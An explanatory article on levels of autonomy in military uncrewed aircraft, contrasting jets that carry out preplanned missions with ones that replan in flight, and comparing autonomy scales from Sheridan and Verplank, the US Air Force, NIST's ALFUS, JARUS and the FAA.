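# Levels of autonomy in military aircraft: from carrying out a programmed plan to performing a mission

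## Carrying out a plan and performing a mission

Autonomy in a military aircraft is the ability of its onboard software to do part of the flying or fighting without human direction at the time. Crewed aircraft already have some autonomy. Scharre and Horowitz (2015), in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, give the example of a system that takes over the controls when a disoriented pilot is about to fly into the ground. In an uncrewed aircraft, software can do much more, including choosing the route, managing the sensors and, in principle, releasing weapons.

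Most armed drones of the past two decades made little use of that possibility. A pilot on the ground controls the American MQ-9 Reaper over a satellite link, and the aircraft can do very little without it. Air forces now want combat aircraft that keep working when an enemy jams the radio. According to ExecutiveGov's *F-22 Pilot Directs YFQ-44A CCA in Airborne Control Test*, the US Air Force plans to have 500 collaborative combat aircraft (CCA) ready for combat by 2032. These are uncrewed jets built to fight alongside crewed ones.

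Uncrewed aircraft differ in how much people decide before take-off. In mission execution, the aircraft carries out a plan that people prepared, including any fallback actions they listed. In mission performance, people give the aircraft a goal and limits, and its software makes a plan and revises it as conditions change.

"Carrying out a plan" and "performing a mission" are descriptive labels, and no published doctrine appears to define them as a pair. The nearest use comes from the US Navy's aviation command, NAVAIR (2026), after a test in which a virtual F/A-18 fighter directed uncrewed BQM-177A jets to defend patrol areas against simulated intruders. A Navy official described an autonomous aircraft flying "in execution of a mission" as a foundation for future "autonomous mission planning". Industry uses the words more loosely. In European Security & Defence's *Government Autonomy Starter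 Kit and MQ-20 Avenger® Used to Support Autonomous* (2026), the manufacturer General Atomics applies "autonomous mission execution" to software that estimates an airborne target's range from passive infrared readings, which involves much more than following a route.

A more established distinction separates automation from autonomy. Automation means acting by predefined rules without human input at the time. Joyce's *Beyond the Buzzwords*, an article for the Australian air force, summarises it as "If Condition X is met, do Action Y." Autonomy means choosing among courses of action without human direction at the time. The *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016) by the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Secretary of Defense, draws the same distinction. Under its definition, an autonomous system must be able to put together courses of action and select among them, while a system bound by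 rules that permit no deviation is automated. Official documents differ on how much choice a system must have to count as autonomous. *Platform Autonomy*, from JAPCC, a NATO air power centre, defines autonomy as the capability to accomplish a "pre-defined mission", which an aircraft that only executes a plan could do.

### A fixed radar, a lost link and a mobile radar

Suppose an uncrewed jet sets out to destroy a fixed air-defence radar. Commanders approved that target before take-off and ruled out attacks on anything else. Halfway there, jamming cuts the radio link to the operators. A few minutes later, the jet's receivers pick up a second radar, on a truck parked beside the route ahead. Nobody knew about it when planners drew the route.

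A jet built for mission execution has a mission file that lists waypoints, each with a position, height, speed and arrival time. The file also lists triggers, which are measurable conditions that the software checks repeatedly during the flight, and a prepared fallback for each trigger. When the link goes silent, a timer starts. After, say, two minutes, the trigger condition is true and the software looks up the matching fallback.

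Today's remotely piloted aircraft have a crude fallback for losing their control link. An Air & Space Forces Magazine article on a framework from the Mitchell Institute, an air power think tank, describes them flying a triangular pattern until fuel runs low and then returning to base. Planners who expect jamming might instead program the aircraft to continue to the target.

The truck-mounted radar is harder to handle. If the planners wrote no entry for an unlisted radar, the jet flies straight past it and may not survive. If they wrote an instruction to go home, the jet abandons the strike, even when a five-minute detour would have saved it. The two triggers also conflict, since the jet is meant to carry on after losing its link but turn back after detecting a new radar, so somebody must rank them before take-off. *Artificial Intelligence Approaches To UCAV Autonomy* (2017) still listed identifying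 threats outside the pre-programmed mission brief among the capabilities to expect of future systems.

A jet built for mission performance carries a different kind of file. It contains the goal (destroy the radar at these coordinates before a certain time) and the limits: attack only the approved target, stay out of a neighbouring country's airspace, keep a fuel reserve. It also contains models of the jet's own performance and of likely threats. When the second radar appears, the software works through a cycle:

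1. It estimates the situation. Several bearings on the signal give a rough position for the truck, and the signal's characteristics suggest the type of radar and the reach of any missiles that go with it.
2. It generates options, such as staying on the route, going around to the north or south, or turning back.
3. It checks each option against the limits and discards those that break one.
4. It picks the best of the remainder and flies the first part of it.
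5. It takes new measurements and starts again.

Repeating the cycle matters because the truck can move. If the signal stops, the estimate of the truck's position becomes less certain over time, and a detour that looked safe may need to be wider. The aircraft accounts for the lost link in the same cycle by ruling out any option that needs a human's consent.

### The contrast in formal terms

Mission execution amounts to a finite table that pairs each condition the planners foresaw with an action they prepared. The software finds the condition that holds and carries out the matching action. If several conditions hold, it picks one by a fixed order of priority. If none holds, it applies a default, usually "fly to the next waypoint".

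Mission performance amounts to a repeated choice. Let b be the software's current estimate of the situation, expressed as probabilities, and let V be the value of an outcome on a scale that people set beforehand. At each step the software chooses

a* = the action a with the highest E[V | a, b], among those actions that satisfy every limit,

where E[V | a, b] is the average value expected from action a, given the estimate b. New measurements then change b, and the software chooses again.

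In an invented example of how the rule works for the jet and the two radars, destroying the fixed radar adds 100 points and losing the jet subtracts 40.

| Option | Chance of destroying the target | Chance of losing the jet | Expected value | Within limits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay on the route | 60% | 35% | 46 | Yes |
| Detour to the north | 80% | 10% | 76 | Yes |
| Detour to the south | 90% | 5% | 88 | No, enters closed airspace |
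| Attack the mobile radar, then continue | 85% | 10% | 81 | No, target not approved |
| Go home | 0% | 2% | −0.8 | Yes |

The jet takes the northern detour, although two other options score higher, because the limits exclude them before the comparison. People also keep some control over the result by setting the scale of values. If they valued the jet at more than ten times the target, the jet would return home under the same rule and probabilities.

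Real planners are more complicated than this. They search over long sequences of actions and usually settle for a good plan when finding the best one would take too long. Their probabilities are also only as sound as the threat models behind them. A jet that badly underestimates the range of the truck's missiles will choose a bad detour, even if its reasoning is consistent.

### Why the boundary is one of degree

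The rule for mission performance does not require machine learning, in which software derives its behaviour from data. *Towards an ASP-Based Architecture for Autonomous UAVs in Dynamic Environments* (2014) uses answer set programming, a form of logic programming in which people state the conditions a solution must meet and a general-purpose solver finds one. In its program, one rule generates candidate sequences of actions, constraints remove those that miss the goal, and another statement selects the best of the rest.

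In one of the paper's scenarios, radio relays fail while a drone is flying back to restore contact with its base. The drone detects that the base is out of radio contact, contrary to the plan, so it computes a new plan and flies further south. Its partner has no information about the failure and keeps to the original plan. The scenario is similar to the radar example. It shows that replanning has a drawback, because two aircraft that started with a shared plan can end up following different ones once the link is down.

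*Planning for Mission Efficiency, Robustness, and Resilience for Unmanned Autonomous Systems (UASs)* (2026) uses integer linear programming, a decades-old method for finding the best combination of whole-number choices under constraints, to compare strategies for a fleet that has to cover an area containing threats. Letting the drones' waypoints overlap, so that one drone can cover for the loss of another, gave a markedly higher probability of success than planning for efficiency alone. Adapting the mission as it unfolded did better still. Planners can build overlap into a fixed plan, so the gain from adapting is the one relevant to performing a mission rather than carrying out a plan. These are theoretical results about route planning, and how well they would hold up against a real air defence is an open question.

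Some specialists would not call such planners autonomous. Williams discusses this objection in a footnote to his chapter in Williams and Scharre's *Autonomous Systems*, which NATO's Allied Command Transformation published in 2015. By this argument, a system that uses only linear optimisation and random sampling, and whose designers know the probabilities of its possible outputs, may be just a very complicated automatic process. Williams doubted that useful systems could rely on such methods alone and reserved true self-government for software that learns and adapts. The same chapter describes a 2004 study by a NATO industry group that set a less demanding standard. It included a category for the "autonomous non-learning system", in which fixed rules produce goal-directed behaviour. That category suits the logic-based and linear planners better, because their algorithms are fixed but produce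 plans that nobody wrote.

The distinction is also hard to draw because a long enough list of fallbacks can look like adaptation. Planners could give the plan-executing jet separate entries for an unlisted radar to the left or right of the route, near or far, with plenty of fuel or little. An observer watching the jet fly around the radar could not tell that the manoeuvre came from a table. Planners could even run a planning program on the ground for every case in a finite list and load the stored answers into the jet, which would then behave in those cases exactly as if it were planning in flight.

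However, a table of planned responses cannot cover every situation. Twenty true-or-false conditions already make more than a million combinations, and some conditions, such as a truck's position, have many more than two possible values. A useful test is therefore to give the aircraft a situation that its planners did not list. An aircraft that executes a plan falls back on its default, while one that performs a mission produces a response specific to the situation, good or bad. Most real designs would fall between these two, for example by choosing among a few stored plans, or by rerouting freely between waypoints while keeping the attack fixed. Since 1978, engineers have tried to capture these gradations in numbered scales.

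Two tests from the autumn of 2026 show the range between carrying out a plan and performing a mission. *Navy Tests Mission Planning for Autonomous Aircraft* (Ryan, 2026) describes a US Navy demonstration that connected human mission planning directly to autonomous flight execution, so that an MQ-20 jet flew a plan people had made. ExecutiveGov described a demonstration in which an F-22 pilot sent broad tactical instructions to a YFQ-44A, one of the new CCA, and the jet's software worked out the manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks in real time. The YFQ-44A was performing a mission, but only within a single order, and the pilot still decided what the next order would be.

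The choice between the two designs affects testing. If the table is short, testers can check row by row whether each prepared action is acceptable. With a planner, they can only sample situations and examine the resulting actions. Air & Space Forces Magazine describes the behaviour of aircraft that take goals instead of scripts as "logical, but not always predictable".

### Three questions behind the word "autonomous"

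*Northrop Grumman's YFQ-48A CCA completes first fully autonomous flight* (Stassis, October 2026) reported on a new uncrewed jet and mentioned the Air Force's aim of having 500 "autonomous" aircraft by 2032. ExecutiveGov called the same planned 500 "semi-autonomous". The word "autonomous" conflates three separate questions, and neither label answers them: what the aircraft can do, what it is permitted to do, and who chose the target.

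In the radar example, the mission-performing jet may well have the sensors, weapons and software to destroy the truck, but it isn't permitted to, because its limits confine it to the approved target. A person chose that target before take-off, even though the jet found its own way there. An aircraft can therefore be very capable of changing its plan without being allowed to choose what it attacks.

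A weapon that follows a simple rule can also choose its own target. The Israeli Harpy, which Williams and Scharre cite as a rare exception to the general pattern of human control, is a loitering weapon that searches a wide area for enemy radars and dives into one that matches its target parameters. This rule is far simpler than the planning cycle of the mission-performing jet, yet the Harpy picks the particular radar that it hits. Such selection is central to the US policy definition in use since 2012, under which a weapon system is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further human intervention.

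Scharre and Horowitz similarly distinguish between a machine's complexity, its relationship to a human controller, and the type of task it takes over. They argue that calling a machine autonomous is meaningless without naming the task. They compare a toaster with a land mine. Both work by simple switches with no human involved once they are active, but their risks are obviously different.

The usual terms for the relationship between human and machine refer to a loop of decision and action. A human is in the loop when the machine waits for approval before each action. A human is on the loop when the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. A human is out of the loop when nobody can intervene in time. When the link is working, the mission-performing jet might propose the northern detour and wait for an answer, which keeps the operator in the loop. It might instead fly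 the detour unless the operator cancels it, which puts the operator on the loop.

Jamming puts the operator out of the loop in either case, as it does the operator of the plan-executing jet. By this usage, that jet becomes "fully autonomous" when its radio fails, although its software still only looks up rows in a table. The loop terms also apply to each task separately. The uncrewed wingmen described in Air & Space Forces Magazine would manoeuvre with a human on the loop, but the flight lead would still have to consent to any use of weapons.

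Someone therefore has to decide in advance what an armed aircraft may do when nobody can communicate with it. Scharre, in the opening chapter of Williams and Scharre, lists the options: return to base, continue reconnaissance, strike fixed targets that commanders approved beforehand, hunt for mobile targets, or fire back when attacked. The same planning software could support all of these options, but the last two would also leave the choice of target to the machine.

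## Numbered scales of autonomy, 1978 to 2022

The first widely used scale of autonomy came from research on underwater robots. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people control remote vehicles and mechanical arms under the sea, including cases where a computer does part of the work. Their scale has ten levels. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, restated it in general terms, so that it fits any decision a person and a computer share:

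1. The computer gives no help, and the human does everything.
2. The computer offers a full set of options.
3. The computer narrows the options to a few.
4. The computer suggests one option.
5. The computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves.
6. The computer allows the human a limited time to veto before it acts.
7. The computer acts, then always informs the human.
8. The computer acts, and informs the human only if asked.
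9. The computer acts, and its own program determines whether to inform the human.
10. The computer decides everything and acts without regard to the human.

For any one decision, the human is in the loop up to level 5, on the loop at level 6 and out of the loop from level 7 up. The scale ranks levels by who has the final say and leaves out how the computer makes its choice, so no level marks the change from following a plan to replanning. Software that offers an operator five good routes needs a capable planner but is only at level 2, below a land mine, which works at level 10 with a simple switch.

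Parasuraman and colleagues also divided a task into four functions (gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out), each of which could have its own level of automation, rather than treating the task as a single decision. A jet might collect and analyse radar signals with no human help but leave the choice of response to its operator. They cautioned that automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it, and can create new demands for coordination.

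### The Air Force's Autonomous Control Levels

The US Air Force Research Laboratory began developing a scale specifically for uncrewed aircraft in about 2000. Bruce Clough's team there reasoned that research on human performance could suggest measures, because the new software was replacing a pilot's decisions. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Autonomy Question* (2014), the team settled on the observe, orient, decide, act cycle, a model of combat decision-making already familiar to the Air Force.

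The version that Clough published in 2002 runs from 0 to 10. At each level it lists what the aircraft must perceive, how it must analyse the situation and coordinate with others, what it decides, and what it can then do. In outline, the decisions are these:

| Level | Name | What the aircraft decides |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Remotely piloted vehicle | Nothing; a remote pilot flies it |
| 1 | Execute preplanned mission | When to follow the mission and abort plans loaded before take-off |
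| 2 | Changeable mission | When to follow stored plans, or new ones that people transmit |
| 3 | Robust response to real-time faults and events | How to compensate for failures, and whether to give up the mission |
| 4 | Fault/event adaptive vehicle | A new route when events require one |
| 5 | Real-time multi-vehicle coordination | Routes that anticipate conditions, within a plan assigned to a group |
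| 6 | Real-time multi-vehicle cooperation | Coordinated routes to meet a goal assigned to the group |
| 7 | Battlespace knowledge | Its own tasks in support of the group's goal |
| 8 | Battlespace cognizance | Group tactics for a strategic goal, including targets of opportunity |
| 9 | Battlespace swarm cognizance | Its own tactical goals and targets |
| 10 | Fully autonomous | Almost everything, with little guidance |

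Onboard replanning begins at level 4. At level 2, people can change the mission during the flight, but they do the replanning on the ground and send the new plan to the aircraft. A level 3 aircraft can keep flying with a damaged control surface, but if it can no longer do the job, it turns back instead of working out another way to do it. The laboratory's earlier list, from about 2000, had different names for most of the levels but also placed onboard route replanning at level 4.

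At level 4, however, people still assign the tactical plan, and the aircraft revises only its path. People assign goals instead of plans at level 6, and the aircraft begin to choose targets at level 8. The change from carrying out a plan to performing a mission therefore spans several levels, over which the number of aircraft working together and their authority over targets also increase. A lone aircraft with an excellent planner has trouble rising above level 4, because the next levels require a group.

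The team's definition of full autonomy has the same difficulty, because it combines what the aircraft can do with what it is permitted to do. As Air & Space Forces Magazine quotes it, a fully autonomous aircraft receives goals from people, translates them into tasks, carries those out without human intervention and "has authority to make all decisions".

### ALFUS and its three axes

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tried to separate some of these quantities. In 2003 it brought together people from more than 20 government organisations that worked with uncrewed land, sea and air vehicles. *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (Huang, Messina and Albus, 2007) sets out the group's results after 17 workshops.

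Their example of what was wrong with earlier scales is a washing machine. It completes a whole cycle without human help, but nobody would call it highly autonomous, because its task is simple and nothing unexpected happens inside the drum. ALFUS therefore has three axes:

- Mission complexity covers the number and difficulty of subtasks, the amount of collaboration, the knowledge required and the planning that the system does in real time.
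- Environmental complexity covers conditions such as terrain, weather, obstacles, jamming and enemy action.
- Human independence covers how much of the mission people spend intervening, how much of the plan they write, and how general their instructions are.

In ALFUS, "level of autonomy" refers only to human independence, and the other two axes supply its context. The group renamed the overall concept "contextual autonomous capability".

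Huang and colleagues proposed measuring environmental complexity by dividing the number of choices open to the machine by the number that would meet its objectives. Suppose a jet can take any of 20 headings. If all 20 are safe, the complexity is 20/20 = 1. If a radar leaves only four safe headings, it is 20/4 = 5, and if no heading is safe, it is infinite. The group used the example of a vehicle crossing a bridge to show that the ratio alone is too crude. The only way to go may be correct, which gives a ratio of 1, but a bridge barely wider than the vehicle is much harder to cross than a broad one. They suggested adding a grade for difficulty and left the details to later work.

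To score a system, an assessor breaks its mission into tasks and then into subtasks, and marks each of the smallest subtasks on every relevant metric. Weights reflect how much each metric matters. With n metrics, marks m₁ to mₙ and weights w₁ to wₙ, the score for a subtask is

S = (w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … + wₙmₙ) / n.

The assessor then averages the subtask scores, again with weights, to score the larger tasks and finally the mission. Huang and colleagues illustrate the calculation with a ground vehicle on a reconnaissance mission. For the subtask of moving to a standoff position, the vehicle gets 6 on a metric with a weight of 1 and 8 on a metric with a weight of 1.2, so its score is (6 × 1 + 8 × 1.2) / 2 = 7.8.

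This formula divides by the number of metrics. Dividing by the sum of the weights, 2.2, would give about 7.1. With the same weights, the formula would turn two perfect marks of 10 into a score of 11, on a scale that stops at 10. The group had not decided whether the weights should add up to a fixed number, and for the time being it recommended only weights of zero or one, which exclude or include a metric.

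Averages can also conceal a critical weakness. A machine with poor perception cannot carry out sophisticated tactics, however good its tactical software is. If it scored 3 for perception and 9 for tactics, the average of 6 would overstate its ability, and the lower score would be a better guide. Huang and colleagues made the same point and suggested using the minimum in such cases.

They were more doubtful still about merging the three axes into one number. They gave three combinations of scores that each add up to 15:

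| Mission complexity | Environmental complexity | Human independence |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 5 | 8 |
| 7 | 2 | 6 |

A machine with the middle set of scores does simple jobs with little supervision, while one with the bottom set handles complex missions but only in easy surroundings. Their totals are the same, but an air force that expects jamming and hostile radars could not use one in place of the other. The working group generally thought that a single index oversimplified matters.

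ALFUS still includes a summary scale from 0 to 10, which programmes can adapt. At levels 1 to 3, people make the decisions and supply waypoints. At levels 4 to 6, they supply tactical goals and approve decisions, while the machine does limited planning in real time. At levels 7 to 9, they supply strategic goals, and at level 10 they do almost nothing. Replanning therefore starts at about level 4, as it does on the Air Force's scale, but a single aircraft can reach a higher level on the ALFUS scale.

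### The two radar jets on three scales

The two jets in the radar example, one carrying out a plan and the other performing a mission, show how much a rank depends on the scale. The ranks here cover only the choice of route when the truck-mounted radar appears.

| Scale | Plan-executing jet | Mission-performing jet |
|---|---|---|
| Sheridan and Verplank | 1 if planning before take-off counts; 7 or higher if it does not | 5 or 6 with a working link; 7 or higher when jammed |
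| Autonomous Control Levels | 1 | 4 |
| ALFUS, by the instructions people give | 1–3 | 4–6 |
| ALFUS, by the time people spend interacting when the link is jammed | 10 | 10 |

On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, the mission-performing jet's level can change even though its planning software stays the same. It is at level 5 if it proposes the northern detour and waits for approval, and at level 6 if the operator has only a limited time to cancel. If its communications are jammed, it is at level 7 or higher, depending on whether a report after landing counts as informing the human.

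The plan-executing jet's level depends on whether the assessor counts decisions made before take-off. Planners chose the jet's response in advance, so an assessor who includes their work would put it at level 1. An assessor who looks only at the flight would put it at level 7 or higher, because the machine acts without approval. The Autonomous Control Levels avoid this ambiguity because they refer directly to preloaded plans and onboard replanning.

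The summary scale of ALFUS (Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems) combines the source of a vehicle's waypoints and the amount of human interaction on a single axis. At one level, people supply the waypoints and interact with the vehicle 66 to 95 per cent of the time. This suits a ground robot whose operator keeps sending it new waypoints, but not a jet that receives all its waypoints on the runway and then flies for an hour in radio silence. The jet would rank near the bottom of the scale by the source of its waypoints but at the top by interaction time.

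ALFUS could resolve the conflict with a separate metric, the share of the mission plan that people prepared in advance. This is close to 100 per cent for the plan-executing jet and much lower for the mission-performing one. But if an assessor gives the metric a weight of zero, the two jets look equally independent under jamming, and a buyer who reads only the final level can't tell that the metric was left out.

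### The 2012 case against levels

The Defense Science Board concluded in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) that the US Defense Department should stop debating levels of autonomy. It argued that an aircraft can be at several levels at once, because it performs some functions under close human control and delegates others to software, and that how much is delegated changes during a mission. The board also thought that levels directed too much attention to the computer and too little to how people and computers achieve a result together.

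The board also expressed concern, in passages that Air & Space Forces Magazine quotes, that people in the field often said "autonomy" when they meant automated operation. It pointed out that the department's uncrewed systems flew without remote control only briefly, in extreme circumstances such as a lost link. The same article reports that General Atomics described its Predator B, which the Air Force calls the Reaper, as able to fly either under remote control or "fully autonomous". An aircraft following a stored route would be at about level 1 on the Air Force's scale.

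In place of levels, the board proposed examining a system from three angles. Applied to the radar example, they lead to more specific questions than a number does:

- **Echelon** concerns which people share the work with the software, from the operator of one aircraft to the commander of the whole mission. An operator might approve the detour, while only the mission commander could add the truck to the list of targets.
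- **Mission phase** concerns how the division of work changes over time. People choose the target before take-off, software handles the route, and a person may have to consent again before the attack.
- **Trade-offs** concern what a design gives up to gain something else. One of them is between following an existing plan efficiently and recognising that the plan is no longer valid.

That trade-off is the closest the board's framework comes to describing the difference between the two radar jets. A system that is too slow to change its plan can get stuck with the wrong one, but changing too readily may waste fuel on false alarms and make it hard for other aircraft to coordinate with it. A level on a scale from 1 to 10 doesn't show how a design should balance those risks.

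War on the Rocks' *Between a Roomba and a Terminator* likewise calls the search for a unified scale vain. It favours the three dimensions that Scharre and Horowitz use (human control, complexity and type of task) and treats them as independent.

The board's argument is stronger against a single level for an entire aircraft than against levels for particular functions, which Parasuraman and colleagues had already proposed in 2000. A US Air Force paper on future systems described "flexible autonomy", in which each function has its own level and control of a task, or even a whole vehicle, passes back and forth between people and software.

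### Levels as a language for buyers and engineers

People who write requirements for aircraft still need a way to state how much independence they want. "Autonomous" is too vague for a contract, and a full analysis of every function, echelon and mission phase is hard to present to a senior official. Huang and colleagues expected the summary levels of ALFUS to meet this need, with detailed metrics beneath them for engineers and testers. They also suggested that risk grows with the gap between the capability a mission requires and what the machine has. A buyer could then state the required level on each axis and check where a machine falls short.

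However, different communities have produced different scales, so "level 4" means little unless both sides know which scale it refers to. The National Academies' *Leveraging Unmanned Systems for Coast Guard Missions* (2020) describes how developers and manufacturers established levels of automation to fit their own industries.

The Mitchell Institute made the most direct argument for a common scale in combat aviation. Penney, Olsen and Deptula (2022) contend in *Beyond Pixie Dust* that pilots and officials often treat autonomy as something to sprinkle over a hard problem, without knowing which software they need. Engineers may not know how to turn a pilot's expectations into a design. The three want a "language" in which pilots can describe the behaviour they expect without learning to program, and argue that it would also help pilots to trust the aircraft over time.

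This account of how military programmes go wrong is plausible, and the Defense Science Board's alternative does not fully meet the need it identifies. But it does not establish whether levels speed up development or build trust, which would require comparing programmes that used a common scale with programmes that did not.

Their framework has a "Warfighter View" and an "Engineer View". The Warfighter View follows the way combat pilots organise their work, and sorts functions into three categories:

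- **Core** functions keep the aircraft flying and navigating.
- **Mission** functions include managing sensors, carrying out tactics and releasing weapons.
- **Teaming** functions let the aircraft work with others, crewed or uncrewed.

Each category has levels from 1 to 5, so an aircraft gets a profile instead of a single rank. A jet could be at level 5 for core functions, level 2 for mission functions and level 3 for teaming, meaning it flies itself well but relies on people for most tactical decisions. Having separate levels meets part of the Defense Science Board's objection, because an aircraft can be at several levels at once. It also solves the problem of the lone aircraft on the Autonomous Control Levels, since better planning no longer has to come with a larger group.

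The Engineer View breaks each function that pilots ask for into what the software must accomplish, what hardware and software can do it, and what data they need. Suppose pilots want the jet to avoid a newly detected radar without asking for help. The software would have to estimate the radar's position, predict the range of its missiles and compute a safe route within the fuel limit. This would require technology such as receivers, a processor and a planning program, and data such as terrain maps, the jet's performance figures and recordings of known radar signals. If the recordings cover only older radars, the engineers can tell the pilots at this stage that the aircraft may misjudge a new one.

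Weapon release fits poorly in Penney and colleagues' scheme because it shares the "mission" category with sensor management. The consequences of an error are very different, and commanders may want tight control over one and none over the other. A single level for the category would hide these differences. The scheme works better if each feature within a category gets its own level, though this makes descriptions longer as well as more precise.

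### Does adaptation require machine learning?

An aircraft at a high level of autonomy does not have to learn in order to adapt its plan. The logic-based drone, for example, computed a new route from fixed rules. The Engineer View lists training data among the inputs that a function may need, but not every function needs it.

Machine learning does not guarantee adaptation either. Engineers could train software on the ground to recognise radar signals, freeze it before take-off and install it in a jet that can only look up a prepared response. The jet would use machine learning but could not make a new plan.

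Machine learning becomes more useful when the situation falls outside the models that programmers wrote. A fixed planner can calculate a detour if it has the range of the truck's missiles. If the signal matches no known radar, the planner needs an estimate of that range. Software trained on many signals might provide a reasonable one, but it might also give a wrong one with high confidence. The case for machine learning therefore depends on how unfamiliar the situation is likely to be, which is hard to tell from a level of autonomy.

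The 2007 ALFUS framework defined autonomy as a system's own ability to sense, perceive, analyse, communicate, plan, decide and act. It left open whether learning should be included, so its scale can rank a machine as highly autonomous even if it never learns during its missions.

### The JARUS levels, and a military borrowing

Civil regulators need to know who is responsible for safety when software takes over part of a pilot's job. The Joint Authorities for Rulemaking on Unmanned Systems (JARUS), a group of aviation authorities that drafts recommendations for drone rules, addressed this in *JARUS methodology for evaluation of automation for UAS operations* (Bloch-Hansen, Llucia and colleagues, 2023). The methodology assesses the automation of individual functions and, at each level, the roles of the manufacturer, operator, pilot, service providers and regulators.

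EU Drone Port's *JARUS Methodology for Evaluation of Automation* lists six levels, numbered from 0 to 5, and illustrates them with control of an aircraft's speed:

| Level | Name | The human's role | Example: airspeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Manual operation | Performs the function unaided | Sets the throttle without an airspeed reading |
| 1 | Assisted operation | Performs the function with support | Sets the throttle using a display of speed and its limits |
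| 2 | Task reduction | Leads while the machine does part of the work | Chooses the speed; the machine adjusts the throttle |
| 3 | Supervised automation | Monitors continuously and can intervene | Supervises while the machine chooses the speed |
| 4 | Manage by exception | Need not monitor, but must be available | Receives an alert if the speed breaches set limits |
| 5 | Full automation | Gives directions beforehand and observes the outcome | Has no monitoring role |

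Like Sheridan and Verplank's scale, this one ranks human involvement and has no level at which replanning begins. At level 5, people may still do all the planning before the flight. If their links were jammed, the plan-executing jet and the mission-performing jet could both be at level 5 for following their routes, because no human could intervene in either.

The scheme also captures the difference between them through the "operational design domain", the set of conditions in which designers intend a function to work. Each level applies within such a domain. An unlisted radar beside the route lies outside the domain of a jet with no prepared response to it. A jet that can replan may have a domain that includes such radars, if testers have shown it can handle them. Two aircraft at the same level can therefore differ greatly in what they can handle, so the level means little unless the domain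 is stated. EU Drone Port notes that designers can reach level 5 either by using advanced technology such as artificial intelligence or by strictly limiting the domain.

JARUS later warned that levels such as its own can lead to oversimplification when people apply them to a whole system. Its *Whitepaper on the Automation of the Airspace Environment* (2024) states that "systems aren't automated, rather functions are automated", and that calling a system fully autonomous assumes that the technology for every necessary function is equally mature.

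The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) reached a similar position in its *Safety Framework for Aircraft Automation* (2025), which cites the JARUS levels among others but proposes four categories for individual tasks. Assistive automation helps the pilot perform the task. Supervised automation performs the task while the pilot monitors it. Alternative automation needs no monitoring while it operates, but the pilot must take over in conditions it cannot handle. Autonomous automation must handle every condition, because the pilot has no means of performing the task.

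The FAA's last category is stricter than level 5 of the JARUS scheme, which designers can meet by narrowing the conditions of use. The plan-executing jet's lookup table would probably not qualify for the FAA category, since its planners cannot list every situation. The FAA also advises against words that personify machines, such as "teaming", which Penney and colleagues use for one of their three categories.

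The JARUS levels also appear in military writing, in a looser form. In the Australian air force article of December 2025, Joyce cites the JARUS document for "Level 5 Full Autonomy", at which an aircraft determines its own flight path, selects targets and engages them without human intervention. Joyce calls level 4 "Semi-Autonomy". In EU Drone Port's account, level 5 is "Full Automation" and level 4 is "Manage by Exception", and the levels apply to functions and do not concern targets. JARUS wanted to reserve the word "autonomy" for systems that operate entirely independently. The change of name matters because Joyce urges readers to distinguish automation from autonomy.

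The relabelling also makes it unclear which level current aircraft have reached. Joyce describes uncrewed jets such as Australia's MQ-28A Ghost Bat as semi-autonomous, with a human on the loop. That continuous supervision corresponds to level 3 of the JARUS scheme, whereas at level 4 the human can stop watching until an alert arrives. If "semi-autonomous" means level 4, the label implies that these aircraft are more independent than Joyce's own description suggests.

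Joyce expects fully autonomous combat aircraft to remain a challenge for the 2040s, and compares their development with the 43 years between a Japanese laboratory's autonomous car of 1977 and Waymo's taxis in Arizona in 2020. One comparison cannot establish how fast combat aircraft will advance, and the forecast covers functions that may mature at very different times. An uncrewed jet can already control its airspeed at level 5, for example, but when it might select and engage targets at that level depends on what governments permit as well as on what the software can do.

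## Combat aircraft that followed a plan, 2000 to 2015

The first uncrewed combat jets mostly carried out stored plans. Before take-off, engineers loaded a route and fallbacks. Software then flew the aircraft along the route while an operator monitored it and approved changes. But by 2005, one of these jets, Boeing's X-45A, could also work out a new route in flight.

By contrast, the ground crews of the remotely piloted Predator and Reaper make the decisions themselves, including when to fire. GAO's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2006), a report by the US Congress's audit office, describes the data link through which the operator of a Predator B would release its weapons. Signals take time to travel each way, so the crew always reacts a little late. Breaking Defense's *Navy, Northrop Score Historic First With (Mostly) Successful X-47B Drone Carrier Landings* (2013) calls that lag intolerable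 for landing on an aircraft carrier, where a small error can put the aircraft in the sea.

### The Navy's plans for 2020

In 1999 the Office of Naval Research (ONR), which funds science for the US Navy, began planning for the uncrewed aircraft of 2020. It imagined groups of aircraft that would divide tasks among themselves and adjust to jamming, losses and software crashes. A human would set the mission at a high level, and software would handle everything else, from take-off to judging when the mission was complete.

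The National Research Council's *Review of ONR's Uninhabited Combat Air Vehicles Program* (2000), by a committee advising the US government, concluded that none of this was "remotely possible" at the time. The committee supported the general direction, but many members thought the plan too ambitious about autonomy. ONR's scenarios assumed, for example, that an enemy had cut off satellite communications completely. The committee believed the scenarios required autonomy and networking orders of magnitude beyond what anyone could foresee.

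One obstacle was recognising targets. After more than 25 years of heavy investment, software could identify only selected targets in the open, and camouflage easily defeated most of this software. The committee thought reliable recognition might take another 25 years. It also doubted that armed forces would accept lethal swarms that changed their plans in flight. It recommended starting with direct remote control, then moving to aircraft that carry out high-level commands, and allowing more independence only as commanders gained confidence.

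The committee offered its own scale of autonomy, from 0 (a human initiates everything) to 5 (no human intervention). Most automation in combat aircraft was at level 2, where a person switches on a function such as an autopilot. Because communications would be unreliable in combat, the committee expected uncrewed aircraft to need level 3 or 4. At level 3, the machine handles many activities within a task that a human has set, and at level 4 it can also start actions itself. The committee advised against pursuing level 5 for these aircraft, even if it had technical advantages, because commanders have to coordinate all their forces.

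However, the committee rated one part of mission performance, path planning (calculating a route), as mature technology that needed demonstrations more than further research. The National Research Council's *2001 Assessment of the Office of Naval Research's Aircraft Technology Program* (2001) found that the first two demonstrations ONR had proposed barely addressed autonomy, while the third jumped abruptly to aircraft that would replan and react to threats without a radio link. The council advised ONR to concentrate its limited money on decision aids for commanders and on rapid, adaptive mission planning.

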